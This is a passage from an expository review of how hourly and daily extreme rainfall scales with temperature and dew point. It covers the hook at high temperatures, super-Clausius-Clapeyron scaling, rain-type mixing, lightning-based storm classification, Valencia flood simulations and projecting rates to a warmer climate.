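Early studies mostly sorted rain by air temperature, and the results varied widely from place to place. In the tropics the rate was often negative. One reason is that hot air is often dry. Air at 20 °C and 80 percent relative humidity has a vapour pressure of 1866 pascals, while air at 30 °C and 40 percent has 1695, about nine percent less. Sorting by air temperature puts the hotter, drier air ten degrees higher on the scale, but sorting by dew point puts it 1.5 degrees lower because it holds less moisture. The problem is worst in parts of the tropics where the hottest days come in the dry season, under clear skies.

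Rates are more consistent when measured against dew point. In *Consistent large-scale response of hourly extreme precipitation to temperature variation*, Ali, Fowler and colleagues (2021) did this for more than 7,000 hourly gauges in six large regions of the world. At more than 60 percent of the gauges the rate was between one and two times the CC rate, which they took as 6.5 percent per degree. The median peaked in the tropics at about one and a half times the CC rate. At the regional scale, rates clustered around the CC rate, though Europe's was higher. Hourly extremes had consistently higher rates than daily ones.

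A rate based on dew point is steadier, but it measures only the last step from temperature to rain, and converting it to a rate per degree of warming requires a projection of the dew point. In the earlier land–ocean example, vapour over land increased by 4.3 percent per degree of local warming, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.65 degrees in dew point. If the local air supplied the storm's moisture, a rainfall increase of 7 percent per degree of dew point would then be only about 4.5 percent per degree of local warming.

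### The hook

In many places, extreme rain plotted against air temperature rises, peaks and then falls, a shape hydrologists call the hook. The peak comes at around 20 °C in the middle latitudes, and in much of the tropics only the falling part remains. Long records of annual maxima show a global increase in extreme rain, whereas the hook, taken literally, would mean that further warming makes the heaviest rain lighter in hot places. The hook also gives analysts no single slope to extrapolate. Researchers have proposed several physical and statistical explanations for it.

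Lack of moisture is the most direct explanation for the hook, the drop in extreme rainfall at high temperatures. Before testing it, Sun and Wang, in *Causes for the Negative Scaling of Extreme Precipitation at High Temperatures*, tried to rule out the statistical explanations. They used satellite rainfall, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather by a model fed with observations), a global climate model and a fine-grained model of the United States. They kept only the warm seasons of 2001 to 2013, to avoid mixing winter and summer rain, and discarded every temperature bin with fewer than 1,000 values. The hook remained in all 16 regions they examined.

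They attribute the hook to the saturation deficit, the amount of vapour that air would have to gain to become saturated, which is large on hot days over land. Dry air mixes into the rising cloud, reduces its buoyancy and weakens the updraught, so less vapour condenses. In the global model, this mixing mattered far more than the evaporation of falling rain. That part of the argument rests on a single model with a grid of about 200 kilometres, too coarse to represent individual storm clouds, but the hook itself appeared in all four datasets.

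Another explanation for the hook is that storms lower the temperatures they are paired with. Storm clouds block sunlight and evaporating rain cools the air, so the heaviest storms end up in bins cooler than the air they formed in. To test this, Sun and Wang sorted storms by the air temperature 24 hours before their peak. The hook remained over land. Cooling by the storms accounted for less than a quarter of the temperature difference between the cooler and the hottest bins in most land regions, compared with more than 60 percent in most ocean regions.

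Ghausi, Zehe and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion about land in *Thermodynamically inconsistent extreme precipitation sensitivities across continents driven by cloud-radiative effects*. They used satellite measurements of radiation and a model of the heat balance at the surface to estimate how warm each rainy day would have been under a clear sky, then recalculated the rates for daily rain. The median rate rose from −4.9 to 6.1 percent per degree of air temperature in the tropics and from −0.5 to 2.8 in the middle latitudes, and the hook disappeared. Some dry regions, including parts of the Middle East and the western United States, kept a negative rate, which Ghausi and colleagues attribute to lack of moisture.

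The two tests remove different effects. In a monsoon, wet weather can last for days, so the temperature 24 hours before a storm's peak may already be low because of cloud. Sun and Wang's test would miss that cooling. The correction by Ghausi and colleagues adds the most degrees to the wettest days, which by itself tilts the line upwards. Its result also depends on how accurately the cooling is estimated, and their model's typical error for daily land temperature was 3.8 degrees. Cloud plausibly explains much of the negative rate in the humid tropics, and dry air much of it in arid regions, but the balance elsewhere is unsettled.

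Short storms can also produce a hook. Suppose a hot-weather storm delivers 60 millimetres an hour but lasts only 30 minutes, while a cooler storm delivers 40 millimetres an hour for the full hour. The hourly total is 30 millimetres for the hot storm and 40 for the cooler one, even though the hot storm was more intense. Daily totals exaggerate the effect. Sun and Wang found that the fall at high temperatures generally became gentler from daily to half-hourly data, as expected if short storms contribute to it, but usually did not disappear.

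Finally, if the analyst uses bins of fixed width, the hottest ones may contain too few hours. A small sample tends to underestimate a very high percentile because it seldom includes an event that rare. In a bin with 100 independent hours, the chance that even one exceeds the true 99.9th percentile is under ten percent, so the largest value in the bin is usually too low.

### A test in the Upper Colorado basin

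A hook can appear even when extreme rain increases with moisture at every gauge. Switanek, Abermann and colleagues (2025), in *Precipitation-temperature scaling*, showed this with hourly data from the Upper Colorado River basin for 1951 to 2023. When they pooled all stations and months and sorted the hours by dew point, a hook appeared. After they standardized the data separately for each station and calendar month, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the hook vanished and extreme rain rose across the whole range.

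*Leveraging normalized data to improve point-scale estimates of precipitation–temperature scaling rates* (Switanek, Abermann and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, omits this comparison but gives figures that help explain it. At a dew point of about 5 °C, the top one percent of hours averaged 3.60 millimetres in May and 0.36 in July, a tenfold difference at the same moisture. In July, at about 11 °C, the average was 5.83 millimetres at stations above 1,800 metres and 1.49 at lower ones. The mix of stations and months changes from one dew-point bin to the next, so if the highest dew points come mostly from low-lying stations in midsummer, where extremes at a given dew point are weaker, the pooled curve bends down at the high end. *Reassessing hourly precipitation–temperature scaling* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that mixing hours of the day can cause a similar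 problem at gauges in China.

In the 2025 version, the bin at −3 °C contained about 50 times as many extreme hours as the bins at 16 or 17 °C. These counts overstate the evidence, because heavy rain often lasts for more than an hour. After an hour in the top 0.1 percent, the next hour was also in the top 0.1 percent 14 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if hours were independent. According to the 2026 version, hours in the top 0.1 percent had to be about 12 hours apart to be nearly independent, and hours in the top 1 percent had to be about 24 hours apart.

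A referee in the open review of *Precipitation-temperature scaling* objected that standardizing does not solve the problem on its own. It also moves more data to the upper end of the scale, so part of the improvement may come from larger samples there. Another referee pointed out that Visser and colleagues had already introduced standardized pooling. After standardizing, the highest values are hours that were unusually moist for their station and month, so January and July hours can share a bin, and a real decline confined to the most humid summer days could be lost among them. The test shows that pooling can create a hook, but it does not refute Sun and Wang, who sorted by air temperature and had already excluded winter and bins with little data.

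### A fitted slope against a fixed seven percent

The 2026 version also tests whether a slope estimated from local data predicts extreme rain better than the textbook value. For every station and month, Switanek and colleagues took the largest hourly or daily rainfall and the average dew point. The monthly average dew point predicted the largest hourly rainfall better than the dew point in the hour of the storm did. It is also more practical to use, because nobody knows in advance which hour of a future month will bring the heaviest rain.

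They then expressed each dew point as a departure from the normal value for its station and month, and each rainfall as a percentage of normal. To these normalized data they fitted

y = a · b^x

where x is the dew point anomaly, y the rainfall and b the growth factor per degree. A value of 1.08 for b means eight percent. One competing model fixed b at 1.07, and another fitted the curve to the raw, unnormalized values. Each model had to predict data that had played no part in the fit, either one year at a time or one half of the record from the other half (1951–1987 and 1988–2024). A skill score of zero means no better than always predicting the normal value, and a score of one means no error. The table gives the best score for each model.

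| Test | Fixed 7% | Fitted, raw data | Fitted, normalized data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, one year left out at a time | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Daily, one year left out at a time | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Daily, one half predicts the other | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

For hourly rain, the fixed slope's error was almost twice that of the normalized fit. For daily rain predicted across decades, which is closest to the task of an engineer planning ahead, its error was only about a third larger than the normalized fit's, and slightly smaller than that of the slope fitted to raw data. The table also makes the fitted models look somewhat better than they are, because each score is the best of 16 combinations of distance and season, chosen with the same data that produced the score. That choice made little difference to the fixed slope's score.

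When Switanek and colleagues fitted raw hourly data pooled from the whole basin and the whole year, the score fell to 0.30, which was worse than using no local slope at all. The winter daily data show the reason. The largest daily totals at stations near 3,000 metres averaged more than twice those at stations near 1,500 metres, although the higher stations have lower dew points. In a fit to the raw values, the effect of altitude therefore appears as an effect of moisture. After normalization, the winter data gave a positive rate.

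Switanek and colleagues scored the models by comparing predicted and observed averages of the monthly maxima, grouped by dew point anomaly, so a good score is only weak evidence of how well a model estimates rare extremes such as the 100-year level. The models also received the observed dew point for the years they had to predict, so the scores do not test how well anyone can project the dew point.

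The fitted slopes also varied strongly with the season, which explains much of the disadvantage of a fixed value. For hourly rain, the median across stations was 4.6 percent per degree in January and 17.0 in June. For daily rain, it ranged from 5.2 percent in December to 12.9 in June, and at some stations the summer rate was about three times the CC rate. These rates come from comparing moister and drier years for the same calendar month, so they fall somewhere between a day-to-day rate and a warming response. They may also reflect the number of storms, not just the moisture in each one. An unusually moist June in a dry basin probably brings more storms, so the largest of the month is likely to be heavier even if the typical storm is no more intense.

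## Rates above seven percent

In many records of hourly rain, extremes increase with temperature faster than the CC rate, often about twice as fast. Hydrologists call this super-scaling. Over three degrees, a storm's rainfall increases by 23 percent at 7 percent per degree and by 48 percent at 14 percent per degree. Which rate an engineer should use depends on the cause of the steeper slope. The slope may carry over to a warmer climate if warmth makes thunderstorms themselves that much heavier, but it may not if it comes from pooling two kinds of rain.

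### Two explanations

The dispute began in 2008, when Geert Lenderink and Erik van Meijgaard analysed 99 years of hourly rain from De Bilt in the Netherlands. On cool days, the extremes rose with temperature at about the CC rate. On days averaging above 12 °C, they rose about twice as fast, at 14 percent per degree. A regional climate model gave a similar rate for large parts of Europe. According to the University of Potsdam's *Extreme Rainfall* (2025), more than 1,000 later works have cited the Dutch result.

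Other researchers soon found the same bend elsewhere. *Overview of Observed Clausius-Clapeyron Scaling of Extreme Precipitation in Midlatitudes* lists records from Austria, Romania and other parts of Europe in which the slope steepens at around 10 to 12 °C. In Vienna, though, the bend depended on the height at which the analysts measured temperature. The 99th percentile of hourly rain rose by about 14 percent per degree when surface temperature was above 12 °C, but it rose by 7 percent per degree over the whole range when they used the temperature several kilometres up, where the clouds are.

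Super-scaling is explained by a feedback inside the storm. More vapour condenses in warmer air and releases more latent heat, which makes the rising air more buoyant. The updraught strengthens and draws in more moist air from below and from the sides, which supplies still more vapour. In the earlier formula for a storm's rain, P ≈ ε·M·q_base, the vapour q_base grows by seven percent per degree. For the rain to grow by 14 percent per degree, the mass of air entering the storm, M, must also grow by about 6.5 percent per degree.

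Stronger updraughts alone probably cannot raise the scaling to 14 percent per degree. *Storm type effects on super Clausius–Clapeyron scaling of intense rainstorm properties with air temperature* (Molnar, Fatichi and colleagues, 2015) cites a calculation by Jessica Loriaux and co-workers, who modelled a single plume of cloud that mixes with the air around it. Its rain increased by about 10 percent per degree, 7 from moisture and 3 from faster ascent. A rough estimate gives a similar contribution from ascent. Convective available potential energy (CAPE) is the energy that buoyancy can give to a kilogram of rising air. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, a 7 percent increase in CAPE raises the greatest possible updraught speed by about 3.4 percent. To get close to 14 percent, Loriaux's model needed additional effects, such as more moisture flowing in from the sides.

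The rival explanation is statistical and depends on the difference between two kinds of rain. Stratiform rain falls steadily from wide sheets of slowly rising cloud, typically along a weather front. Convective rain falls from the narrow, fast updraughts of showers and thunderstorms, and is much more intense. *Unexpected rise in extreme precipitation caused by a shift in rain type?* (Haerter and Berg, 2009) proposed that the steep slope reflects a change from stratiform to convective rain. *Changes in extreme precipitation and their dependence on temporal resolution and precipitation classification* (Berg, Haerter and Hagemann, 2010) reports that frontal rain dominates in winter and at low temperatures, while thunderstorms dominate at high temperatures. A curve through the pooled data therefore runs from stratiform extremes at low temperatures to convective extremes at high ones, so it rises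 faster than a curve for either kind alone.

Pooling had the opposite effect in the Upper Colorado basin, where it made a rising curve bend down. In both cases the make-up of the bins changes with the covariate. Lenderink and van Meijgaard (2009) replied to Haerter and Berg under the same title and maintained that the mechanics of convection could produce the steep slope.

Extremes of convective rain taken alone should increase faster than the CC rate if the feedback is responsible, and at the CC rate if mixing is. Testing this requires a reliable way to tell which kind of rain a gauge has recorded.

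### First attempts to separate the two kinds of rain

Berg, Moseley and Haerter (2013), in *Strong increase in convective precipitation in response to higher temperatures*, used cloud observations to separate convective from stratiform rain. They matched five-minute data from 90 gauges in southwestern Germany, about 700 station-years in all, with reports that human observers made every three hours. They classified rain as convective if the observers reported cumulus or cumulonimbus clouds, and as stratiform if they reported stratus or nimbostratus. They divided the region into quadrants and gave all the rain in a quadrant the same label for the 90 minutes before and after each report, excluding times when the quadrant had both kinds.

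Stratiform extremes rose with daily temperature at about the CC rate. Convective extremes rose substantially faster between about 10 °C and 22 °C, then levelled off. The humidity data strengthened the case for a physical cause. In convective conditions, relative humidity near the ground fell as temperature rose, so vapour increased more slowly than the CC rate while rain increased faster. Berg and colleagues inferred that convective clouds draw in more moist air from their surroundings when it is warm. They also recognized that mixing the two kinds of rain could make the total rise faster than either, but concluded from their evidence that this was not the whole explanation. One of them, Jan Haerter, had helped to propose that statistical explanation four years earlier.

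Molnar and colleagues used lightning instead of clouds to identify convective storms at 59 stations in Switzerland. They studied whole storms from April to September, separated by at least two dry hours. A storm counted as convective if the station detected lightning within 30 kilometres during the rain or in the half hour before it. The table gives the average increase in the 95th percentile per degree of air temperature.

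| Measure of the storm | No lightning | Lightning | All storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intensity, 10-minute data | 6.5% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Heaviest 10 minutes | 6.9% | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Mean intensity, hourly data | 4.7% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Heaviest hour | 3.9% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

In every row the rate for all storms is higher than the rate for either group, as mixing would produce. At the Wynau station, the rate was about 6 percent for each group and 10 to 11 percent for the two combined. The share of storms with lightning rose from 30 percent at low temperatures to more than 80 percent above 25 °C.

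The results also give the physical explanation some support, because storms with lightning exceeded the CC rate in the ten-minute data by two or three percentage points. A doubled rate would require seven, however, and the rate for these storms' heaviest hours stayed below CC. Molnar and colleagues concluded that doubled CC rates were rare even in convective rain. They had originally submitted the paper under a title that began "Little evidence for super Clausius-Clapeyron scaling".

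Both classifications were coarse. A thunderstorm cell may be only a few kilometres wide and pass over a gauge in minutes, often with stratiform rain around it. A label that covers half a storm system for three hours, or a circle of 30 kilometres, therefore puts some stratiform rain in the convective group. If the stratiform share of that group shrinks as the air warms, the group's scaling could exceed the CC rate for that reason alone.

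### Lightning within five kilometres

Da Silva and Haerter (2025), in *Super-Clausius–Clapeyron scaling of extreme precipitation*, repeated the test with much finer data. They used ten-minute records of rain and dew point from 514 German stations between 2005 and 2020, or 7,405 station-years. Their lightning data came from a European detection network, which registers more than 90 percent of flashes that reach the ground and locates them to within about 500 metres.

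They sorted each ten-minute interval of rain as follows:

- The rain was convective if lightning struck the ground within 5 kilometres of the station during the same ten minutes.
- It was stratiform if no lightning struck within 300 kilometres during the surrounding three hours.
- Everything else, about half of the rain, stayed unclassified.

They paired each interval with the highest dew point of the preceding three hours, counting only dry readings so that the storm's own rain did not distort the measurement. They then divided the intervals into ten bins and took the 99th percentile in each.

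Convective extremes rose with dew point at about 0.9 times the CC rate. Stratiform extremes also rose at close to the CC rate, but were only an eighth as intense. Extremes of all rain combined rose at nearly twice the CC rate. Between 7 and 22 °C, the convective share of the rain grew by about 41 percent per degree, doubling roughly every two degrees. The convective result held when Da Silva and Haerter changed the percentile, the minimum rainfall and the bin width.

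They then loosened the definition of convective rain by widening the lightning radius from 5 to 300 kilometres, and the slope rose from about 0.9 to about 1.5 times the CC rate. The slope was statistically indistinguishable from the CC rate only for radii up to 20 kilometres, or below 10 kilometres with hourly totals, which blur the two kinds of rain further. For stratiform rain, the slope fell from about 1.5 times the CC rate when the definition excluded only lightning within 5 kilometres, to about the CC rate when it excluded lightning within 300.

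Da Silva and Haerter also imitated the coarser definitions that Berg and Molnar used, and found slopes above the CC rate in the same German data. The slope therefore depends on how cleanly the analyst separates the types of rain, which greatly weakens the earlier support for the physical explanation.

The unclassified half is less conclusive. It rose at close to the CC rate, although it should contain both kinds of rain and so might be expected to rise faster. Da Silva and Haerter reproduced the unclassified curve with a simulation in which both kinds follow the CC rate and the chance that rain is convective falls with distance from the nearest flash. But they chose how quickly that chance falls so that the simulation would match the intensity of the unclassified rain, so the agreement shows only that their explanation is possible.

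Using lightning to identify convective rain may also bias the sample. *Maximum updraft velocity beyond CAPE* (2026) notes that updraught speed controls how often lightning flashes, so keeping only rain that falls close to a flash may select storms with strong updraughts at every temperature. This would exclude weak convective showers on cool days and hide part of any strengthening of storms with warmth. Widening the radius does not settle the matter, because a wider circle admits more stratiform rain as well as more convective showers without lightning. A radar-based classification that does not use lightning would be a useful check.

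The University of Potsdam announced that the controversy "may now finally be settled". Harvey (2025), in *'Biggest, baddest' rainfall events are getting worse*, was more cautious, noting that the analysis covered only European storms. Harvey also reports a study of the 2020 Atlantic hurricane season in which extreme short-term rainfall rose at about twice the CC rate. A shift from frontal rain to thunderstorms does not obviously explain that increase, because hurricanes are already convective.

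### How a mixture produces the extra slope

A small calculation shows how two kinds of rain that each follow the CC rate can exceed it together. Suppose the intensity of wet ten-minute intervals follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 for stratiform rain and 8 for convective rain, in arbitrary units. If a share p of the intervals is convective, the chance that an interval exceeds x is

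S(x) = (1 − p) · exp(−x/a) + p · exp(−x/b)

where a and b are the two means. The 99th percentile is the x for which S(x) equals 0.01. With a = 1, b = 8 and p = 0.01, it is 5.32. Convective rain makes up one percent of all the intervals but 51 percent of those above this level.

If the dew point rises by five degrees, each mean grows by 7 percent per degree, to 1.40 and 11.22, and the convective share doubles to two percent. The 99th percentile rises by 75 percent to 9.31, or 11.9 percent per degree. If the share had stayed at one percent, the 99th percentile would have risen to 7.46, exactly 7 percent per degree. The larger convective share accounts for the rest of the increase, although neither kind of storm has grown faster than the CC rate.

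The size of the effect depends on how far the change has progressed. The next table shows the same calculation for other starting shares, with both means still growing by 7 percent per degree.

| Convective share, before and after five degrees | Increase in the 99th percentile per degree |
|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | 8.7% |
| 1% to 2% | 11.9% |
| 2% to 4% | 18.6% |
| 4% to 8% | 16.0% |
| 16% to 32% | 11.9% |
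| 32% to 64% | 11.0% |
| Any share, unchanged | 7.0% |
| 2% down to 1% | 2.3% |

At first there is too little convective rain to affect the 99th percentile much. The slope is steepest as convective rain takes over the top one percent. After that, each doubling of the convective share adds less, until all the rain is convective and the extra increase stops. The transition can multiply the 99th percentile by at most eight, on top of the CC increase, because eight is the ratio between the two means. We would therefore expect the curve to bend upward at 10 or 12 °C in places where thunderstorms start to contribute substantially at about that temperature.

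The extra slope is also smaller for rarer events. A storm that occurs once in 100 years is almost certain to be convective already, so what matters is how many convective intervals occur in a year. If there are n of them, the level they exceed on average once in T years is

x(T) = b · ln(n·T)

With n = 100 and T = 100, doubling n raises the 100-year level by 7.5 percent, or about 1.5 percent per degree if the doubling takes five degrees. Including the growth in b, the level rises by 8.6 percent per degree, compared with 11.9 percent for the 99th percentile. Doubling n would add more if the tail were heavier, up to about 15 percent with a shape parameter of 0.2. Even so, an analyst who measures super-scaling in the top one percent of wet intervals and applies it to the 100-year storm could overestimate the change considerably.

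*How intermittency affects the rate at which rainfall extremes respond to changes in temperature* examines the dry gaps within a period of rain, which, like rain type, can change with temperature. Between 10 and 20 °C the gaps can shrink quickly as temperature rises, so it rains for more of each hour or day, and the total can rise faster than the CC rate. Above 20 to 25 °C the gaps lengthen again and the scaling rate drops. Yin and colleagues point to the frequency of rain as another influence. If wet days become rarer, the remaining ones can intensify faster than the CC rate, and this can happen for moderate rain as well as extremes.

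### Whole storms can still exceed the rate

The extra rain is real even if its origin is statistical, because people under a storm receive the combined total. Much of Europe's extreme rain comes from mesoscale convective systems, clusters of thunderstorms that can span several hundred kilometres and contain both stratiform and convective rain. Da Silva and Haerter found that within these systems each kind of rain followed the CC rate, but the total rose faster. The convective share grew by about 25 percent per degree of dew point, and it increased substantially above 14 °C.

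They also followed individual storms as an observer at a fixed gauge would experience them. They compared storms that began at a dew point of 15 to 20 °C with storms that began at 10 to 15 °C, using the mean intensity that storms of a given length exceed once in five years. This intensity rose faster than the CC rate for storms lasting 15 to 60 minutes, and at the CC rate or more slowly for longer storms. The increase in the convective share also had its greatest effect in the 15-to-60-minute storms. The increase in intensity may therefore be steeper for a city drain that fills within half an hour than for a river that responds to a day of rain.

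The excess seems to be modest for rain over a wider area. Da Silva and Haerter (2026), in *More intense and more dispersed convective cell clusters in European MCSs under higher temperatures*, examined how the structure of German storm systems varies with temperature. In warmer systems, the clusters of convective rain were larger, more numerous and more widely scattered, but the systems were not larger or slower. Rain averaged over areas 10 to 100 kilometres across increased with temperature. About 80 percent of this increase came from higher intensity at each point, which grew at the CC rate. Larger clusters and more numerous clusters each added about 20 percent, and wider scatter subtracted about 20 percent. If these contributions add up, the total grows by a little under nine percent per degree.

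### Simulated storms with stronger updraughts

A simulation can test the physical explanation more directly, because the modeler can run the same storm in a cooler climate and compare the updraughts. Two groups have done this for the flood of 29 October 2024 near Valencia, Spain, in which about 230 people died. The weather station at Turís recorded 771.8 millimetres of rain in 16 hours, including 184.6 millimetres in one hour, a national record.

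Calvo-Sancho, Díaz-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Human-induced climate change amplification on storm dynamics in Valencia's 2024 catastrophic flash flood*, simulated the storm on a one-kilometre grid. They removed the estimated effect of about 1.08 degrees of human-caused warming on temperature and moisture, and ran the simulation again 15 times with different estimates of that effect. Extreme hourly rain was heavier in the present climate by about 20 percent per degree of warming. The area with more than 180 millimetres of rain, the threshold for a red warning, was 55 percent larger.

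The changes inside the storm are consistent with the feedback. The flow of vapour into the storm area rose by 8.5 percent, close to the CC rate for that much warming. CAPE rose by 22 percent, about three times the CC rate, and the strongest updraughts became about 12 percent faster. By the square-root rule, 22 percent more CAPE would allow updraughts 10.5 percent faster, close to the simulated figure. Compounding the increases in vapour flow and updraught speed gives 21 percent, the same as the simulated increase in six-hour rainfall. This is only a rough check, because the speed of the fastest updraught need not change in proportion to the mass of air that the whole storm lifts.

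Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated the same flood in present-day and cooler climates, and found that peak rain rates were about 36 percent higher in the present-day run. The western Mediterranean was about two degrees warmer in that run, so peak rates increased by about 17 percent per degree of sea temperature.

These simulations are the best recent evidence that a convective storm can exceed the CC rate because its updraughts strengthen, but they have clear limits. Results varied widely between runs. Seven of the 15 pre-industrial runs by Calvo-Sancho and colleagues stayed below the 300-millimetre threshold that the present-day run exceeded, and some had stronger updraughts in places. The modellers did not adjust the winds for climate change. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that the work covers a single event and holds the large-scale circulation fixed, so it does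 not show whether such storms have become more likely. Strong updraughts also covered a wider area in the warmer run, so part of the increase could come from a larger share of convective rain.

*Maximum updraft velocity beyond CAPE* also cautions that the simulated speed of updraughts still depends on grid spacing, even at about a kilometre. The idealized simulations described earlier, in which extreme rain stayed close to the CC rate, leave out the fronts and sea winds that fed the Valencia storm. A storm supplied by an unusually warm sea may gain much more CAPE per degree than a typical German thunderstorm, in which case both results could be right.

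### Which slope to extrapolate

If the changing mix of rain types explains most of the German slope, a forecaster can extend 14 percent per degree into a warmer climate only by assuming that the convective share will keep growing as it does from cool days to warm ones. Much of that growth reflects the difference between winter and summer. A January day that becomes three degrees warmer does not acquire the strong sunshine and unstable air of a June day. No physical law requires the convective share to keep growing at the observed 41 percent per degree, which would nearly triple it after three degrees of warming.

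The mixture may still be changing. Molnar and colleagues used peak intensity to estimate how many convective storms Switzerland had each year. The number trended upward between 1981 and 2011 at 90 percent of stations, but the trend was statistically significant at only 30 percent, and they caution that natural variability could be responsible.

Evidence is mixed on whether day-to-day rates predict the response to warming. In *Extreme Precipitation Scaling with Temperature in the Alpine region*, Lehmann, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared present and future climates in a group of models with grids of about 2 to 4 kilometres. They concluded that local day-to-day rates can approximate future changes in heavy hourly rain, though the changes differed between parts of the Alps. They did not examine whether updraughts or the mixture of rain types caused those changes.

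Germany warmed markedly over the past 30 years, but Haerter, Hollstein and Da Silva (2026), in *Do short-duration precipitation extremes follow observed temperature trends?*, found that short-duration extremes showed only a modest increase or none that they could detect. One reason appears to be that the temperature just before rain rose much less than the average temperature, because rain tends to fall in moderate conditions. If, for example, the air before storms warmed by only half a degree for each degree of general warming, a rate of 7 percent per degree would produce an increase of only 3.5 percent per degree of general warming. Thirty years is also a short time for detecting a trend in extremes, so the result does not rule out a response near the CC rate.

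A forecaster therefore needs to know how heavy each kind of rain is at a given dew point, how often each kind occurs, and at what dew points it falls. Some statistical models, such as TENAX, estimate the intensity of storms at a given temperature separately from the temperatures at which storms occur. Physics gives a slope of about seven percent per degree for intensity, at least where updraughts do not strengthen. The other two quantities need their own projections, and an analyst who accounts for them with a single steeper slope assumes that they will keep changing at the same pace.

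## Where warming and floods depart from the rate

An engineer who projects future storms from a day-to-day rate treats the warm days of the present climate as samples of a warmer one. But a warm day differs from a cool day in season, wind and storm type as well as moisture, and long-term warming need not change these in the same way. Updraughts may also strengthen in one region and weaken in another, which alters the local rate. Floods also depend on soil, snow and the size of the river basin, which affect how much of the rain reaches the river.

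### Warm days and a warmer climate

Let T be the dew point, and let Z stand for everything else that affects a storm, such as how stable the air is. The percentage by which extreme rain changes per degree is then roughly

rate ≈ effect of T + (effect of Z) × (change in Z per degree)

The two effects describe how storms work, and may be much the same in 2070 as now. But the change in Z per degree can differ between days and decades, because Z varies from day to day with the season and the weather, and over decades with the climate. Suppose moisture adds 7 percent per degree and the less stable air of warm days adds another 5, making the day-to-day rate 12 percent. If long-term warming leaves the air slightly more stable, and this subtracts 1 percent, the response to warming is only 6 percent per degree.

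Climate models allow a direct test because both rates can be measured in the same simulated climate. Xuebin Zhang and co-workers ran this test in 2017 with a regional model of the Netherlands, and Neelin, Martinez-Villalobos and colleagues review it in *Precipitation Extremes and Water Vapor* (2022). If the day-to-day curve were a fixed law, warming would move storms along it, and the future curve would match the present one. If instead each kind of weather produced more rain at the CC rate, the curve would move right by the amount of warming and up by about 7 percent per degree. With a day-to-day slope of 14 percent, the future curve would then be lower at any given dew point, by 6 percent after one degree of warming and 17 percent after three. The model reproduced a steep curve in the present climate, but with warming the curve moved right and up, at roughly the CC rate.

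Zwiers (2018) presented Dutch observations that support the same conclusion. At five stations between 1957 and 2015, the dew point on wet summer days rose significantly, and summers with higher dew points tended to have a heavier wettest hour. Yet the wettest hour showed no discernible trend. These observations are weaker evidence than the simulation because the record is short. As in the earlier 60-year example, the standard error of the change would be about 15 percent at one station and about 7 percent for the average of five independent stations. An increase of 7 percent would therefore be too small to detect, and one of 14 percent would be barely detectable.

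The simulation used a hydrostatic model, which assumes that gravity balances the vertical change in pressure, so it cannot directly simulate buoyant air accelerating upward in a thunderstorm. If warmth strengthens storms by speeding up this rising air, the model could miss the effect.

Lenderink and colleagues ran three experiments over western Europe using a model without this limitation, on a 2.5-kilometre grid. The first repeated ten wet summer months with the air two degrees warmer and the relative humidity unchanged. The second repeated 11 years of recent weather after adding the average monthly changes in temperature, humidity and wind that a global model projects for 1.5 degrees of global warming. In the third, the global model supplied all the weather, for 1995–2005 and 2089–2099. The table gives results for land below 400 metres, with rates per degree of dew point shortly before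 heavy rain.

| Experiment | Change in number of wet hours | Moderate extremes | Rarest extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform warming | −5% | about 11% | about 11% |
| Recent weather with projected average changes | −12% | below the CC rate | about 10–14% |
| Weather from the global model | −20% | below the CC rate | about 10–14% |

In all three experiments, large parts of the day-to-day curves shifted downward, as Zhang had found, so the curve is not fixed even in a model that simulates thunderstorms. In the two more realistic experiments, the rarest hourly rainfall extremes still intensified about as much as the present-day slope implied. Moderate extremes intensified less, mainly because it rained less often. Lenderink and colleagues suggest that falling relative humidity makes it harder for showers to start, while the hotter ground that comes with it gives the strongest storms more energy.

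The agreement for the rarest hours holds only on average over a large area. In individual sub-regions, the day-to-day rate did not predict the warming response. Western France had the largest response of any sub-region in one of the realistic experiments and nearly the smallest in the other. Each climate was simulated for only 11 years, so much of that difference could be chance. The model also produced too much rain at high dew points, although the error was smallest for the highest percentile.

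Part of the dispute depends on whether the analyst measures the increase in rainfall per degree of dew point or per degree of global warming. In the third experiment, the dew point before heavy rain rose by about 2 degrees, while the world warmed by more than 3.5. An increase of 10 to 14 percent per degree of dew point therefore equals about 5.6 to 7.8 percent per degree of global warming. A storm can thus exceed the CC rate by the first measure and follow it by the second.

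Day-to-day rates can also underestimate how much heavy rain increases with long-term warming. In 2017, Jiawei Bao and co-workers compared the two rates for daily rain in Australia. Their regional simulations reproduced the observed day-to-day rates. The cooling that accompanies heavy rain lowers these rates. With long-term warming, the heaviest daily totals in the same simulations rose faster, by 5.7 to 15 percent per degree depending on the model.

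Where the day-to-day curve has a hook, with extreme rainfall declining at the highest temperatures, using it as a forecast wrongly predicts that warming will reduce extreme rainfall. *The peak structure and future changes of the relationships between extreme precipitation* found that in climate models, both the peak rainfall and the temperature at which it occurs rise with warming, so the current peak does not limit future rain. Peak rainfall increases with the peak's temperature at the CC rate in middle and high latitudes, and faster in most of the tropics. Over land, the average temperature rises much more than the peak's temperature, so dividing the rainfall increase by the average warming gives a lower rate.

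*The future intensification of hourly precipitation extremes* describes a related pattern in a 2017 simulation of the United States on a four-kilometre grid. Hourly extremes increased with temperature in moist surroundings and dropped abruptly in dry ones. A day-to-day rate that combines moist and dry surroundings is of little use to an engineer where the balance between them is about to change.

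Projecting the temperature of rainy days instead of the average temperature can reduce the mismatch. A 2024 European Geosciences Union post, *Using rainy day temperatures to predict the future of 100-year downpours*, describes this approach, which still assumes that the relation between temperature and storm intensity will hold in the new climate. Measuring the warming response locally avoids that assumption, but Li and colleagues found that a well-constrained local estimate would need a record many times longer than any that exists.

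### Regions where the winds change

Even a perfect measurement of how extreme rain responds to warming globally would not give the rate for one region. Pfahl, O'Gorman and Fischer (2017), in *Understanding the regional pattern of projected future changes in extreme precipitation*, split the projected change in daily extremes into thermodynamic and dynamic parts. The thermodynamic part increased extreme rain fairly uniformly around the world, and the regional differences came from the dynamic part, which is due to changes in the speed of rising air.

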